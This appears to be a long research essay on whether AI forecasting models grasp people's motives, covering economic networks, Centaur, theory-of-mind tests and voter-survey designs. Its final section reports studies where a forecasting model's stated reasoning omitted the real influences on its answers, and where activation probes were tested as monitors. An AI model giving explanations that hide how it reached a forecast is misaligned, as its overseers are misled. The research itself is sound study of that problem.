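In the harder test, the network had to trace the effects of a single shock to costs, policy or the economy's natural interest rate. At first it usually got the direction and rough size of the response right. After that its predictions oscillated and overshot, sometimes changing sign when the true response didn't. Gupta and Imas concluded that the network hadn't fully learned the structure of the economy.

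They also fitted a reduced-form regression that predicted each value from past values, like the models Lucas criticised. Its mean squared error was about ten times the network's, so its typical error was about three times as large. The regression also greatly exaggerated the initial effect of the shocks.

After comments from other economists, Gupta and Imas added two corrections. The network had received the economy's parameters and the shocks as inputs, and the regression had not. The simulated economy was also linear, which makes a linear regression hard to beat by much. They then trained a second network on outcomes alone and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. The second network's error was again substantially lower.

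*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* is the title of both the forecasting paper and a critical blog post about it. The post points out that the path of a New Keynesian economy depends only on its parameters and shocks, so the first network had everything it needed to compute the answer. A real forecaster has neither the parameters nor the shocks. The held-out parameters also came from the same distribution as the training ones, which made the test much easier than it sounded. When Apoorva Lal tried parameters further outside the training range, both the forecasts and the predicted responses got worse.

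According to the post, the follow-up result is equally unsurprising because the Kalman filter had only one series to learn from. The post concludes that neither comparison shows what happens when the rules of the economy change.

These criticisms are largely right, but the first experiment suggests that a network can learn a fair approximation of how θ varies with the policy rule, which Lucas said was what the forecaster had to find out. The network received the rule as an input and had examples from many rules, whereas the historical record contains far fewer examples.

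In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained networks on several simulated economies under one policy each, then changed the policy. In one economy, the unemployment benefit rose from 40% to 55% of what a worker produces. Larger benefits let workers hold out for higher wages, so firms advertise fewer jobs. The simulated economy's equations imply that unemployment rises from 6.25% to about 8.9%.

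The table gives the transformer's error after two such changes, on a scale where 1 is roughly the size of the economy's usual fluctuations. The amount of training data was the same in both columns.

| Policy change | Trained under the old policy only | Trained under several policies |
|---|---|---|
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |

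The benefit moved the economy to a state that was not in the network's training data, and its predictions became useless. The stricter central bank kept the economy close to its usual state, so even the network trained on one policy predicted well. A tester who chose only the central bank reform could easily conclude that a system had learned how people respond to policy when it had not.

The low errors in the last column don't show that the network could handle unfamiliar policies, because, as Xu notes, the training data included the same policies as the test. The 4.23 is also not a fair measure of what the network could infer about motives, because the network's inputs included employment and wages but not the benefit, so it had no direct information that the policy had changed.

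In a blog post, kawine calls the Gupta and Imas experiment a proof of capacity, meaning that a network can learn such an economy if it has enough data. But real data contain only one Great Recession and one COVID-19 shock. Kawine argues that a model that reasons in language could do better, because it can read about a policy and work out how people might respond. In early 2020, for example, it could have inferred from news reports that lockdowns would disrupt supply, governments would respond with stimulus, and prices would rise.

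The argument is reasonable. According to the critical blog post, the forecasting paper's numerical model, trained on 10% real and 90% simulated data, predicted extreme deflation with high confidence just as inflation surged. But the reasoning about 2020 is much easier to construct in hindsight, and kawine doesn't test whether a model would have produced it at the time.

### Friedman's view

Milton Friedman, another American economist, argued in an essay that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions succeed, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. As Gupta and Imas recount, he compared economic theory to a formula for the paths of billiard balls. Expert players don't calculate with the formula, but it may still predict their shots well. On this view, if the invented system keeps getting political questions right, it doesn't matter whether it represents anyone's motives.

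Whether that is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, but deciding whether to do a rain dance during a drought requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

An investor who wants to know whether a coalition will survive the year only needs an accurate forecast, so Friedman's standard of judging a model by its predictions is the right one. A coalition deciding whether a new benefit would save it needs to know how voters would respond to that benefit, and past accuracy under the old benefit is poor evidence about this. The same problem can also affect the investor's forecast, because the coalition might introduce the benefit before the year is out.

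Friedman and Lucas disagree less than this contrast suggests. Friedman's standard also covers predictions about new policies, so a model that gets those wrong fails by his standard as well as Lucas's. Lucas based one of his own examples on Friedman's theory of consumer spending, and wrote that nearly everything in his paper was already implicit in earlier work by Friedman and others.

### An unemployment benefit that replaces lost income

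Suppose unemployment rises from 5% to 8% before an election. In the past, the government has lost 1.2 points of the vote for each extra percentage point of unemployment. A reduced-form model of economic voting therefore predicts a loss of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 points. But this time the government has introduced a benefit that fully replaces the income of anyone who loses a job.

A simple structural model might separate two reasons for voting against the government, lost income and blame:

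vote loss = rise in unemployment × [1.0 × (1 − R) + 1.2 × B]

R is the share of lost income that voters expect the benefit to replace, and B is the share of voters who blame the government for the lost jobs. The numbers are invented. Under the old benefit, R was 0.4 and B was 0.5, so the bracket comes to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the two models agree. They differ once the benefit changes:

| Situation | Loss predicted from unemployment alone | Loss predicted from income and blame |
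|---|---|---|
| Old benefit, half of voters blame the government | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Full replacement, half blame the government | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Full replacement that voters expect to end soon (R = 0.7), half blame the government | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Full replacement, a quarter blame the government | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If the government got 52% of the vote last time and needs 50% to win, the first model predicts defeat in every row. The second model predicts a narrow win in rows two and four.

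If R and B were the same at every past election, both models would fit the old data equally well, and those data could not show how the 1.2 points split between income and blame. Estimating that split would require other evidence, such as surveys or data from countries with different benefits.

The second row alone is also a weak test of whether a system understands motives. A regression on disposable income instead of unemployment would also predict a smaller loss, just because incomes had held up. The third and fourth rows are more informative because people's current incomes are the same as in the second row, and only their beliefs about the future or about who is responsible have changed.

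A smaller loss isn't guaranteed, either. Losing a job can also mean losing status and companionship, and people in work may resent paying for the benefit. A generous benefit might also raise unemployment, as in Xu's simulated economy, and voters might blame the government. A system should get credit for predicting the actual result, even if it is the usual 3.6-point loss.

### Collecting cases from real reforms

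Laws that have passed but not yet taken effect are probably the best source of cases. A tester can list them in advance, which prevents leakage and keeps the tester from choosing reforms with convenient outcomes. The tester then keeps those for which a reduced-form model and a structural model give clearly different predictions. Besides benefits, these might include cuts to fuel subsidies, a lower voting age or compulsory voting.

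Reforms that arrive in some places before others are especially useful. If half of a country's regions get the new benefit a year early, the other half show roughly what would have happened without it. The tester has the system forecast the government's vote in every region, then compares the predicted gap between the two groups with the actual gap. It also helps to survey voters beforehand on whether they know of the reform and expect it to last, since Lucas's argument applies to policies that people understand.

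The main limit is the number of cases. Suppose the benefit does reduce the government's loss from 3.6 to 1.8 points, and other factors make vote changes vary across regions with a standard deviation of 3 points. A tester would need about 44 independent regions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Many countries don't have 88 regions, and neighbouring regions often swing together. National reforms are harder to test because each provides only one case.

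Several things also tend to change at once. The United States came close to the invented example in spring 2020, when unemployment rose to almost 15% and Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Many people received more than they had earned at work. But the supplement expired in July, three months before President Trump lost the election, and the same year brought a pandemic, lockdowns and a round of payments to most households, so nobody can say with much confidence how many votes the benefit saved him.

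Governments also don't choose reforms at random. If the governments most afraid of losing an election are the most likely to raise benefits, generous benefits will tend to coincide with heavy losses. A system could learn from this that raising benefits makes governments lose votes, even if it actually reduces the number they lose.

Finally, a forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a government reads that it will lose 3.6 points, introduces the benefit in response and loses only 1.8. The forecast looks wrong, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the benefit. To avoid this problem, the tester can keep forecasts sealed until after the election. If the government already uses the system, the tester can instead ask for two forecasts, one with the benefit and one without, and score the one that matches what the government did. The other forecast remains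 untested, so even after many such cases, the tester would need comparison regions to check whether the system predicted the benefit's effect correctly.

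## Do systems that predict human choices understand human motives?

Reforms and elections are rare, but psychologists have recorded millions of individual choices in controlled experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on such records to predict what a participant in an experiment will do next. Centaur is the strongest published case of a system learning to predict human choices in general, and critics have tested it thoroughly.

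### How Centaur works and how well it predicts

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's whole session as text. In a typical session, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points they won. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the text, such as the instructions.

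They measured accuracy by negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better. With two options, a model that always gives each one 50% scores 0.69, and a model that gives about 64% to every actual choice scores 0.44.

Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better) on participants whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and cognitive models that psychologists had written for individual types of task scored 0.56. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

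That is an out-of-sample result, because the people were new but the experiments were familiar. Three further tests changed the experiments too:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships, with the same underlying task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure: three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain: logical reasoning questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

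The second row slightly overstates Centaur's advantage, because the specialised model took its parameters from a two-option experiment and did hardly better than guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. In the third row, Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but if the questions had the admission test's usual five answers, giving each answer a 20% probability would score 1.61. The extra training therefore improved Centaur's predictions of people's answers to logical reasoning questions, but did not necessarily make those predictions good.

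Later tests mostly support the claim that some of what Centaur learned carries over to new tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, applied Centaur to nine studies of how programmers read code, which is very different from choosing between slot machines. Its predictions were again closer to people's answers than Llama's.

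One of the original experiments comes close to testing an understanding of motives, because participants had to predict what others would do in economic games. In the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted other people's moves 64% of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35% of the time. The human participants had shown the same pattern. Centaur had evidently learned some expectations specific to people.

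### Does Centaur use the task or the pattern of choices?

People's choices in a long experiment are repetitive. Someone who has pressed the left button eight times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the buttons mean. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even when the text described no task. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks.

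Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record of what the participant saw, chose and won.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

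Anyone who understood the third version would have pressed J throughout, but Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when given no instructions, and on two when given only the choices. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so the text beyond the choices did help.

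The third result is the strongest evidence against Centaur understanding motives in the sense used here. The instructions are the part of the text that gives the participant an aim. Changing the aim should change the behaviour, but Centaur largely failed to predict the change. This is because everyone in a given experiment gets much the same instructions, so a model in training learns little from them that it couldn't learn from the record of choices and rewards. An economic forecasting system trained on decades of data about voters who mostly disliked inflation would likewise learn little about how voters with other aims behave.

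Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, replied to the shortcut objection with a much larger test. They trained their own smaller versions of Centaur and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Their measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives:

retention = (guessing score − score with text removed) / (guessing score − score with full text)

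If guessing scores 0.693, a model scores 0.493 with the full text and 0.525 without instructions, its retention is 0.168 / 0.200, or 0.84. That happens to be the average they found:

| Text the model received | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what the participant saw and won | −0.12 |
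| Minimal instructions and the history of choices | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the content of what participants saw and were told about their results, and 12.5% to the instructions. They conclude that the history of choices isn't enough to explain the models' success.

That is convincing for most of the tasks, but the percentages are hard to take literally. A model that merely lacked information could guess and score zero. These models scored below zero, so they were confidently wrong, probably in part because they had not been trained on text with the details blanked out. Training a fresh model on choices alone would show more clearly how well past choices predict the next one. The test also does not refute Liu and Ding's point about instructions, since the models used the rewards and the pictures but made rather little use of the statement of the participant's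 goal.

Centaur shows a different weakness when it has to make choices itself instead of predicting a person's. In the usual test, it receives the participant's real choices so far and predicts only the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a task in which one of two options is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice predicts an adaptable player well and is wrong mainly when the player switches. If the same rule plays the task itself, it keeps repeating its first choice, even after the odds swap.

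When Centaur made its own choices in this game, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. It had predicted the next move better than Llama, but Llama's own play looked more like that of an adaptable player. The players in this comparison were simulated, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with people would be. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both predicting and playing. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in a different task, but Namazova and colleagues did not find it when they ran that task.

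The same check is easy to apply to the invented system. If it forecasts month by month whether a coalition will survive, its accuracy may come from the no-change rule. A tester could instead give the system a description of a coalition and have it simulate the next two years, using each forecast as input for the next. If the simulated coalitions rarely fall, or fall for no reason connected to budgets and elections, the monthly accuracy came from predicting no change.

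### How much of the performance needs a large language model?

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Model size hardly mattered on new participants in familiar experiments. With enough added trainable parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than 100 times as large.

Eight models scored within 0.028 of one another on familiar experiments, but their scores spread over 0.244 on 18 experiments outside the training collection, where the larger models were clearly better. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model with no psychological training scored 0.869 on those 18 experiments. Only three of the 14 trained models beat it there, although all 14 had beaten it on the familiar experiments.

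So most of the models' ability to handle new experiments seems to come from training on a vast amount of text, and fairly little from training on recorded choices. Even the smallest of these models had first been trained on a lot of text, so the study doesn't show what a network trained on choices alone could do. In the invented case, if the system does understand something about voters, it probably learned it before the economic training began.

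Further training can make a model worse at predicting people. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues compared plain language models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The further-trained versions were consistently worse, by 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations on average. These differences are small, but in one Chinese model family the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. A likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. A system trained to reason like a good economist might therefore predict that voters will reason that way too.

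Giving the models details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely changed the accuracy of their predictions (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). A tester should therefore ask the invented system about groups of voters and be wary of its forecasts about individuals.

### Does predicting a choice explain it?

Many cognitive scientists object to Centaur on more basic grounds. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't imply explaining it, and that explanation is the main aim of cognitive science. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's method would fit data from such people just as well. And if Centaur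 had predicted badly, nobody could have said which idea about the mind had been refuted.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes the claim that Centaur handles 160 different tasks. It argues that Centaur performs only one task, finishing a story about somebody in an experiment, and that only the stories differ. The paper accepts that Centaur may keep getting better at finishing them.

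Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, see an "ascription fallacy" here, which is the mistake of assuming that two systems work in the same way because they produce the same output. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but in different ways. Their scoring system gives Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility on one much-studied learning task. Centaur scores 0.96 for matching human behaviour but 0.17 for working as theories of human learning require, partly because it doesn't update its parameters during the task and its memory has no human-like limit. The second score carries half the weight, so the total depends heavily on their judgement of what matters, though it stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when they varied the weights.

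They also tried to show that Centaur's accuracy is not unusual. Five general-purpose language models that could look up material about the task scored between 0.54 and 0.58, against 0.51 for Centaur (lower is better). This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the material included reward information for the current trial, which a participant gets only after choosing. When the researchers removed that information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip. Much of the models' original accuracy may therefore have come from the leaked information.

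The objection about mechanisms holds for Centaur because Centaur was meant as a step towards a theory of the mind, and such a theory has to explain how the mind works. The invented system, however, is an observer of voters and politicians. An observer can understand people without working the way they do, just as a chess coach can foresee a beginner's blunders without being prone to them.

Predicting a vote is different from explaining it, even for an observer. An explanation has to identify something that would have changed the vote. A forecaster that is right only while circumstances stay the same, like the network that predicted orbits without a law of gravity, doesn't do this. One that correctly predicts what happens when beliefs, aims and constraints change has the content of an explanation, even if nobody can read it. Orr and colleagues would reply that an explanation nobody can read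 is of no use to science. That seems fair, and it is a reason to try to extract the explanation from the forecaster.

### Using Centaur to find rules people can read

Binz and colleagues gave an example of such an extraction in the original paper. Participants chose between two products, each of which four experts had approved or rejected. When an expert approved only one of the two, that expert was right 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better.

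The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had chosen a product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a better expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and trusting the best expert. The new rule, which can be stated in one sentence, did as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7.

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) had a language model carry out the whole procedure, repeatedly rewriting the rule to cover cases the previous version had missed. After five rounds, the rules it found scored 80.7 on average, and the best scored 71.7 (lower is better).

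*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) went further and searched for theories without human participants. For 25 rounds, language models proposed theories of a similar choice task, designed experiments to tell them apart and ran the experiments on Centaur. The researchers then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories predicted how many people would choose each product with mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two textbook rules. Theories from the same procedure run on people had an error of 0.018, but they had been developed on those same ten experiments. Centaur evidently simulates people well enough, on a task close to its training data, for this procedure to pick out theories that hold for people.

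These rules describe how people weigh evidence when everyone shares the aim of choosing the better product. They do not cover what happens when aims differ. A tester could still borrow the method by fitting a simple rule to the invented system's political forecasts, then checking whether the cases where the system is right and the rule is wrong depend on people's beliefs or aims.

### Working backwards from actions to motives

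Cognitive scientists have an account of how people understand one another's motives. It assumes that an agent has desires, beliefs about the world and limits on what it can do, and tends to choose the action it believes will best satisfy its desires. An observer works backwards from the action to the combinations of desires and beliefs that would have made it likely. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set this out in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), and found that a computer model based on it inferred the goals of animated figures in a maze much as human viewers did.

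The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(motives given action) ∝ P(action given motives) × P(motives)

In an invented case, a junior partner leaves a coalition after the budget drops its childcare plan, although polls suggest that it would lose seats in an early election. Before it left, it seemed equally likely to care mainly about seats or mainly about childcare. In these circumstances, a party that cared mainly about seats would leave 5% of the time, and one that cared mainly about childcare would leave 40% of the time. Since the party did leave, the probability that childcare was its main motive is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%.

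If the party had instead expected to gain seats, a seat-seeking party would have left 60% of the time, and the probability that childcare was the motive would drop to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 40%.

The inference affects the next forecast. Suppose the prime minister offers to restore the childcare plan, and that a party that cares about childcare would return 90% of the time and a party seeking seats 20% of the time. The chance that the partner comes back is then 82% in the first case and 48% in the second, even though the walkout, the budget and the offer are the same in both. A system that had only learned how often parties return after walking out would give the same forecast in both cases.

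Actions often leave the motive uncertain. A man who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, may not have known it would rain, or may not own one. An observer needs to see several actions in different circumstances to tell these explanations apart, and a test of whether a system can do so needs the same variety. Inferring motives from actions also assumes that people act fairly sensibly on their beliefs, which is more plausible for party leaders than for tired voters.

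### Tests of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The classic test for children is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 similar tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. To get credit for a task, it also had to correctly answer control versions in which the character's belief was true.

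Famous test stories are widely available online, so a model may reproduce the answer without working it out. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the standard answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, still answered that she expected chocolate. This is the same kind of failure as Centaur's with the letter J.

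The more relevant objection for forecasting is that a model may correctly say what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024). In one story, a sealed can of crisps contains mould, and a shopper takes it to the till. In about 96% of such stories, GPT-4o correctly said whether the character knew about the problem. It correctly predicted what the character would do next, such as pay or complain, only about half the time. Reminding the model of its answer about what the character knew, and prompting it to reason in steps, raised the accuracy of its predictions to about 94%.

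GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, which may well have closed the gap. But the study shows how a tester could be misled. A system might describe voters' beliefs perfectly and still ignore them when it forecasts an election. The tester should therefore ask the system to predict the behaviour without first asking about the belief, because that question may prompt the system to use the belief.

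### A two-factor test for the invented system

A tester can get cleaner comparisons than real policy changes provide by describing voters in carefully matched scenarios. Two factors are enough to start with: whether voters blame the government for a price rise, and whether their own income fell. The system gets this text:

"Prices rose by 6% last year, after the government raised fuel tax and a storm closed the main port. Ana and Ben both believe the storm was the main cause. Ana's income fell, while Ben's kept pace with prices. Of 100 voters in Ana's position, how many would vote for the government?"

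Replacing "storm" with "tax" in the second sentence makes the voters blame the government. Replacing "Ana" with "Ben" in the question changes whether the voter's own income fell. Together, these changes give four versions with the same economic figures and almost the same words. The tester swaps the names at random, in case the system responds differently to the names themselves.

The table gives invented results for a survey of real voters and for three systems.

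| Voter's situation | Real voters | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the storm, income kept pace | 48 | 40 | 46 | 47 |
| Blames the storm, income fell | 45 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Blames the tax, income kept pace | 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Blames the tax, income fell | 28 | 40 | 34 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 |

All three systems are almost exactly right on average, so a question about the national result couldn't distinguish them. System A relies on the 6% inflation figure and gives the same answer every time. System B subtracts six votes for each piece of bad news. System C has roughly the right pattern, in which the government loses far more votes over a fall in income when voters hold it responsible. Among the real voters, the government loses 3 votes in 100 over a fall in income if they blame the storm and 12 if they blame the tax. The difference between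 these two losses, which is the interaction between the two factors, is 9 for the real voters, 0 for Systems A and B, and 8 for System C.

If the two factors' effects on real voters simply added up, with no interaction, System B would look as good as System C, and the tester would need another change to tell them apart. The tester could make the opposition responsible for the tax by writing "after the storm closed the main port and a fuel tax passed by the previous government took effect". Voters who blame the tax would then have less reason to punish the present government, but a system that has learned to associate fuel taxes with lost votes would still predict a loss. The tester could also change what the voters want, by adding that Ana and Ben had campaigned for the tax on environmental grounds.

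### Getting the correct answers from real voters

The system's predictions must be compared with real people's answers, because a tester's own idea of what sensible voters would do may be wrong. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a text, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance must come from the text.

Blame is easy to vary in this way. Half of the respondents read an accurate report that stresses the tax's role, and half read one that stresses the storm's. The researchers then ask respondents how they would vote and, to check that the report had an effect, whom they blame. Income is harder to vary because researchers cannot cut people's pay at random. Respondents could imagine a loss, but people often misjudge how they would react. It would be better to recruit people whose incomes are known to have fallen or kept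 pace, and to vary only the report. Within each group, the experiment then fairly tests the effect of blame. The difference between the groups is weaker evidence about income, because people whose incomes fell may also be younger or live in different places. The system's scenarios should describe the same kinds of people and the same reports.

With the numbers in the table, the researchers would need about 910 respondents in each of the four groups, or about 3,600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% significance level. Each group's figure would still be uncertain by about three points either way, so they could not distinguish System C's small errors from a perfect score. One issue in one country is also not enough evidence. The tester would want to repeat the design for hospital waiting lists, crime and rents, and should record the system's answers before the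 survey.

A numerical model could be tested this way only if its inputs included data series for blame and household income, and its training data contained periods when the two moved separately.

If a system can read, the tester can also ask it to infer a voter's belief from their vote, as in inverse planning. Ana's income fell, and she voted for the government. The tester asks how likely it is that she blamed the storm rather than the tax. If both beliefs were equally common beforehand, the survey figures imply a 45 / (45 + 28), or 62%, chance that she blamed the storm. The same vote is weaker evidence for Ben, whose income kept pace, and the chance that he blamed the storm is 48 / (48 + 40), or 55%. System C's own forecasts imply 59% for Ana. If it answers 30% when asked directly, its forecasts and its inferences about motives don't come from one consistent model, however well it did on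 the first four questions.

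## Can a system's stated reasoning or internal activity settle the matter?

A language model can explain its forecasts, but the explanation may not describe how it made them. Suppose the invented system predicts that a government will lose and writes: "Families whose incomes fell blame the government for the fuel tax, so many of them will switch to the opposition." This may be right about the voters' motives, but the system could have derived the forecast from the inflation figure alone and then added the sort of explanation that political journalists usually give. Models can also rely on leaked answers without mentioning them in their stated reasoning.

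An explanation like this implies that the forecast would be different if voters blamed someone else. A tester can check this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the forecast and the explanation change together.

### Removing and inserting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model that its developer had trained with reinforcement learning to make forecasts. Each prompt included news articles related to the question. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and had the model forecast again, averaging its stated probability over three answers. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, compared with how much it usually varied between answers to the same prompt.

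The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the cases, the rank correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning was only 0.215, where 1 would mean that bigger changes in one always came with bigger changes in the other.

The 23% figure is rough, partly because five points is a low threshold for an average of three answers. If the stated probability varied between answers with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, chance alone would push about 35% of cases past the threshold, the same share the researchers found. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be random variation that even an honest explanation wouldn't mention. The other 77% of explanations weren't necessarily honest, because the measure counts any unusual change in wording, even one unrelated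 to the missing article.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one misleading article, written by another language model, to the prompt for each of 489 questions. A language model then judged whether the reasoning cited it:

| | Reasoning mentioned the false article | Reasoning didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast followed the false article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resisted it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

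False evidence easily misled the model, but its reasoning usually mentioned that evidence. Of the 409 questions on which the model followed the false evidence, it failed to mention it on 12, or 2.9%. Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing the 2.9% with the 23%, because the two rates have different denominators. The tasks also differ, because the reasoning can cite an inserted article but not a removed one.

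A tester could adapt the removal experiment to motives by deleting the sentence that says who passed the fuel tax. If the forecast stays the same, blame probably played little part in it, even if the explanation emphasised it (unless the rest of the text implied who passed the tax). If the forecast changes a lot but neither explanation mentions blame, the system has explained its forecasts poorly, though it may be better at using information about motives than its explanations suggest.

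### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning begins

The written reasoning may have little influence on the answer. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. On the main set of 302 questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after full reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model also stated almost the same confidence with and without reasoning.

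Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

A language model can take motives into account even when it answers immediately. It does a great deal of computation while it processes the prompt, before it writes anything, and this could include estimating what voters want. If most of the forecasting happens at this stage, a tester who reads only the written reasoning will miss it.

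What happens at this stage may often be fairly simple. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Much of its skill may therefore consist of picking the most likely answer from the news. Some of the gap probably comes from the questions, because journalists are more likely to mention an outcome in advance if it is already expected.

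### Reading internal activity with a probe

A tester who has the system's weights can examine the network's internal activity. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. An activation probe is a small statistical model that uses these numbers to estimate some fact, such as whether a forecast will turn out right. The inductive bias probe is a very different method, which retrains a copy of the system and examines only its outputs.

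The simplest kind of probe uses this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability. If three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and the constant is 0.1, then the weighted sum plus the constant is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. A real layer has thousands of activations.

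To train their probes, Sarfati and colleagues ran the 8B forecaster on past questions, saved its activations and used a language model to label each answer right or wrong. They then adjusted the probes' weights to give high probabilities to right answers and low ones to wrong answers, without changing the forecaster. After trying all 36 layers and several ways of combining the activations from different words, they chose a probe that reads layer 21.

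They tested it on 3,020 answers to new questions:

| | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one | 0.756 | 0.758 |

When the forecaster's stated confidence was about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe removed much of this overconfidence but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the stated confidence, for instance by temperature scaling, might have reduced the overconfidence as much. The researchers made that comparison in a separate test on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state its confidence accurately. In that test, the adjusted confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

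When the researchers removed or inserted an article, a similar probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of the 1,792 cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases in which the reasoning had stayed the same. The probe can show that the system's confidence has changed when the explanation has not, which is a useful warning. It can't show why the confidence changed, and it would also respond to random variation between answers, so the researchers go too far in calling it a lie detector.

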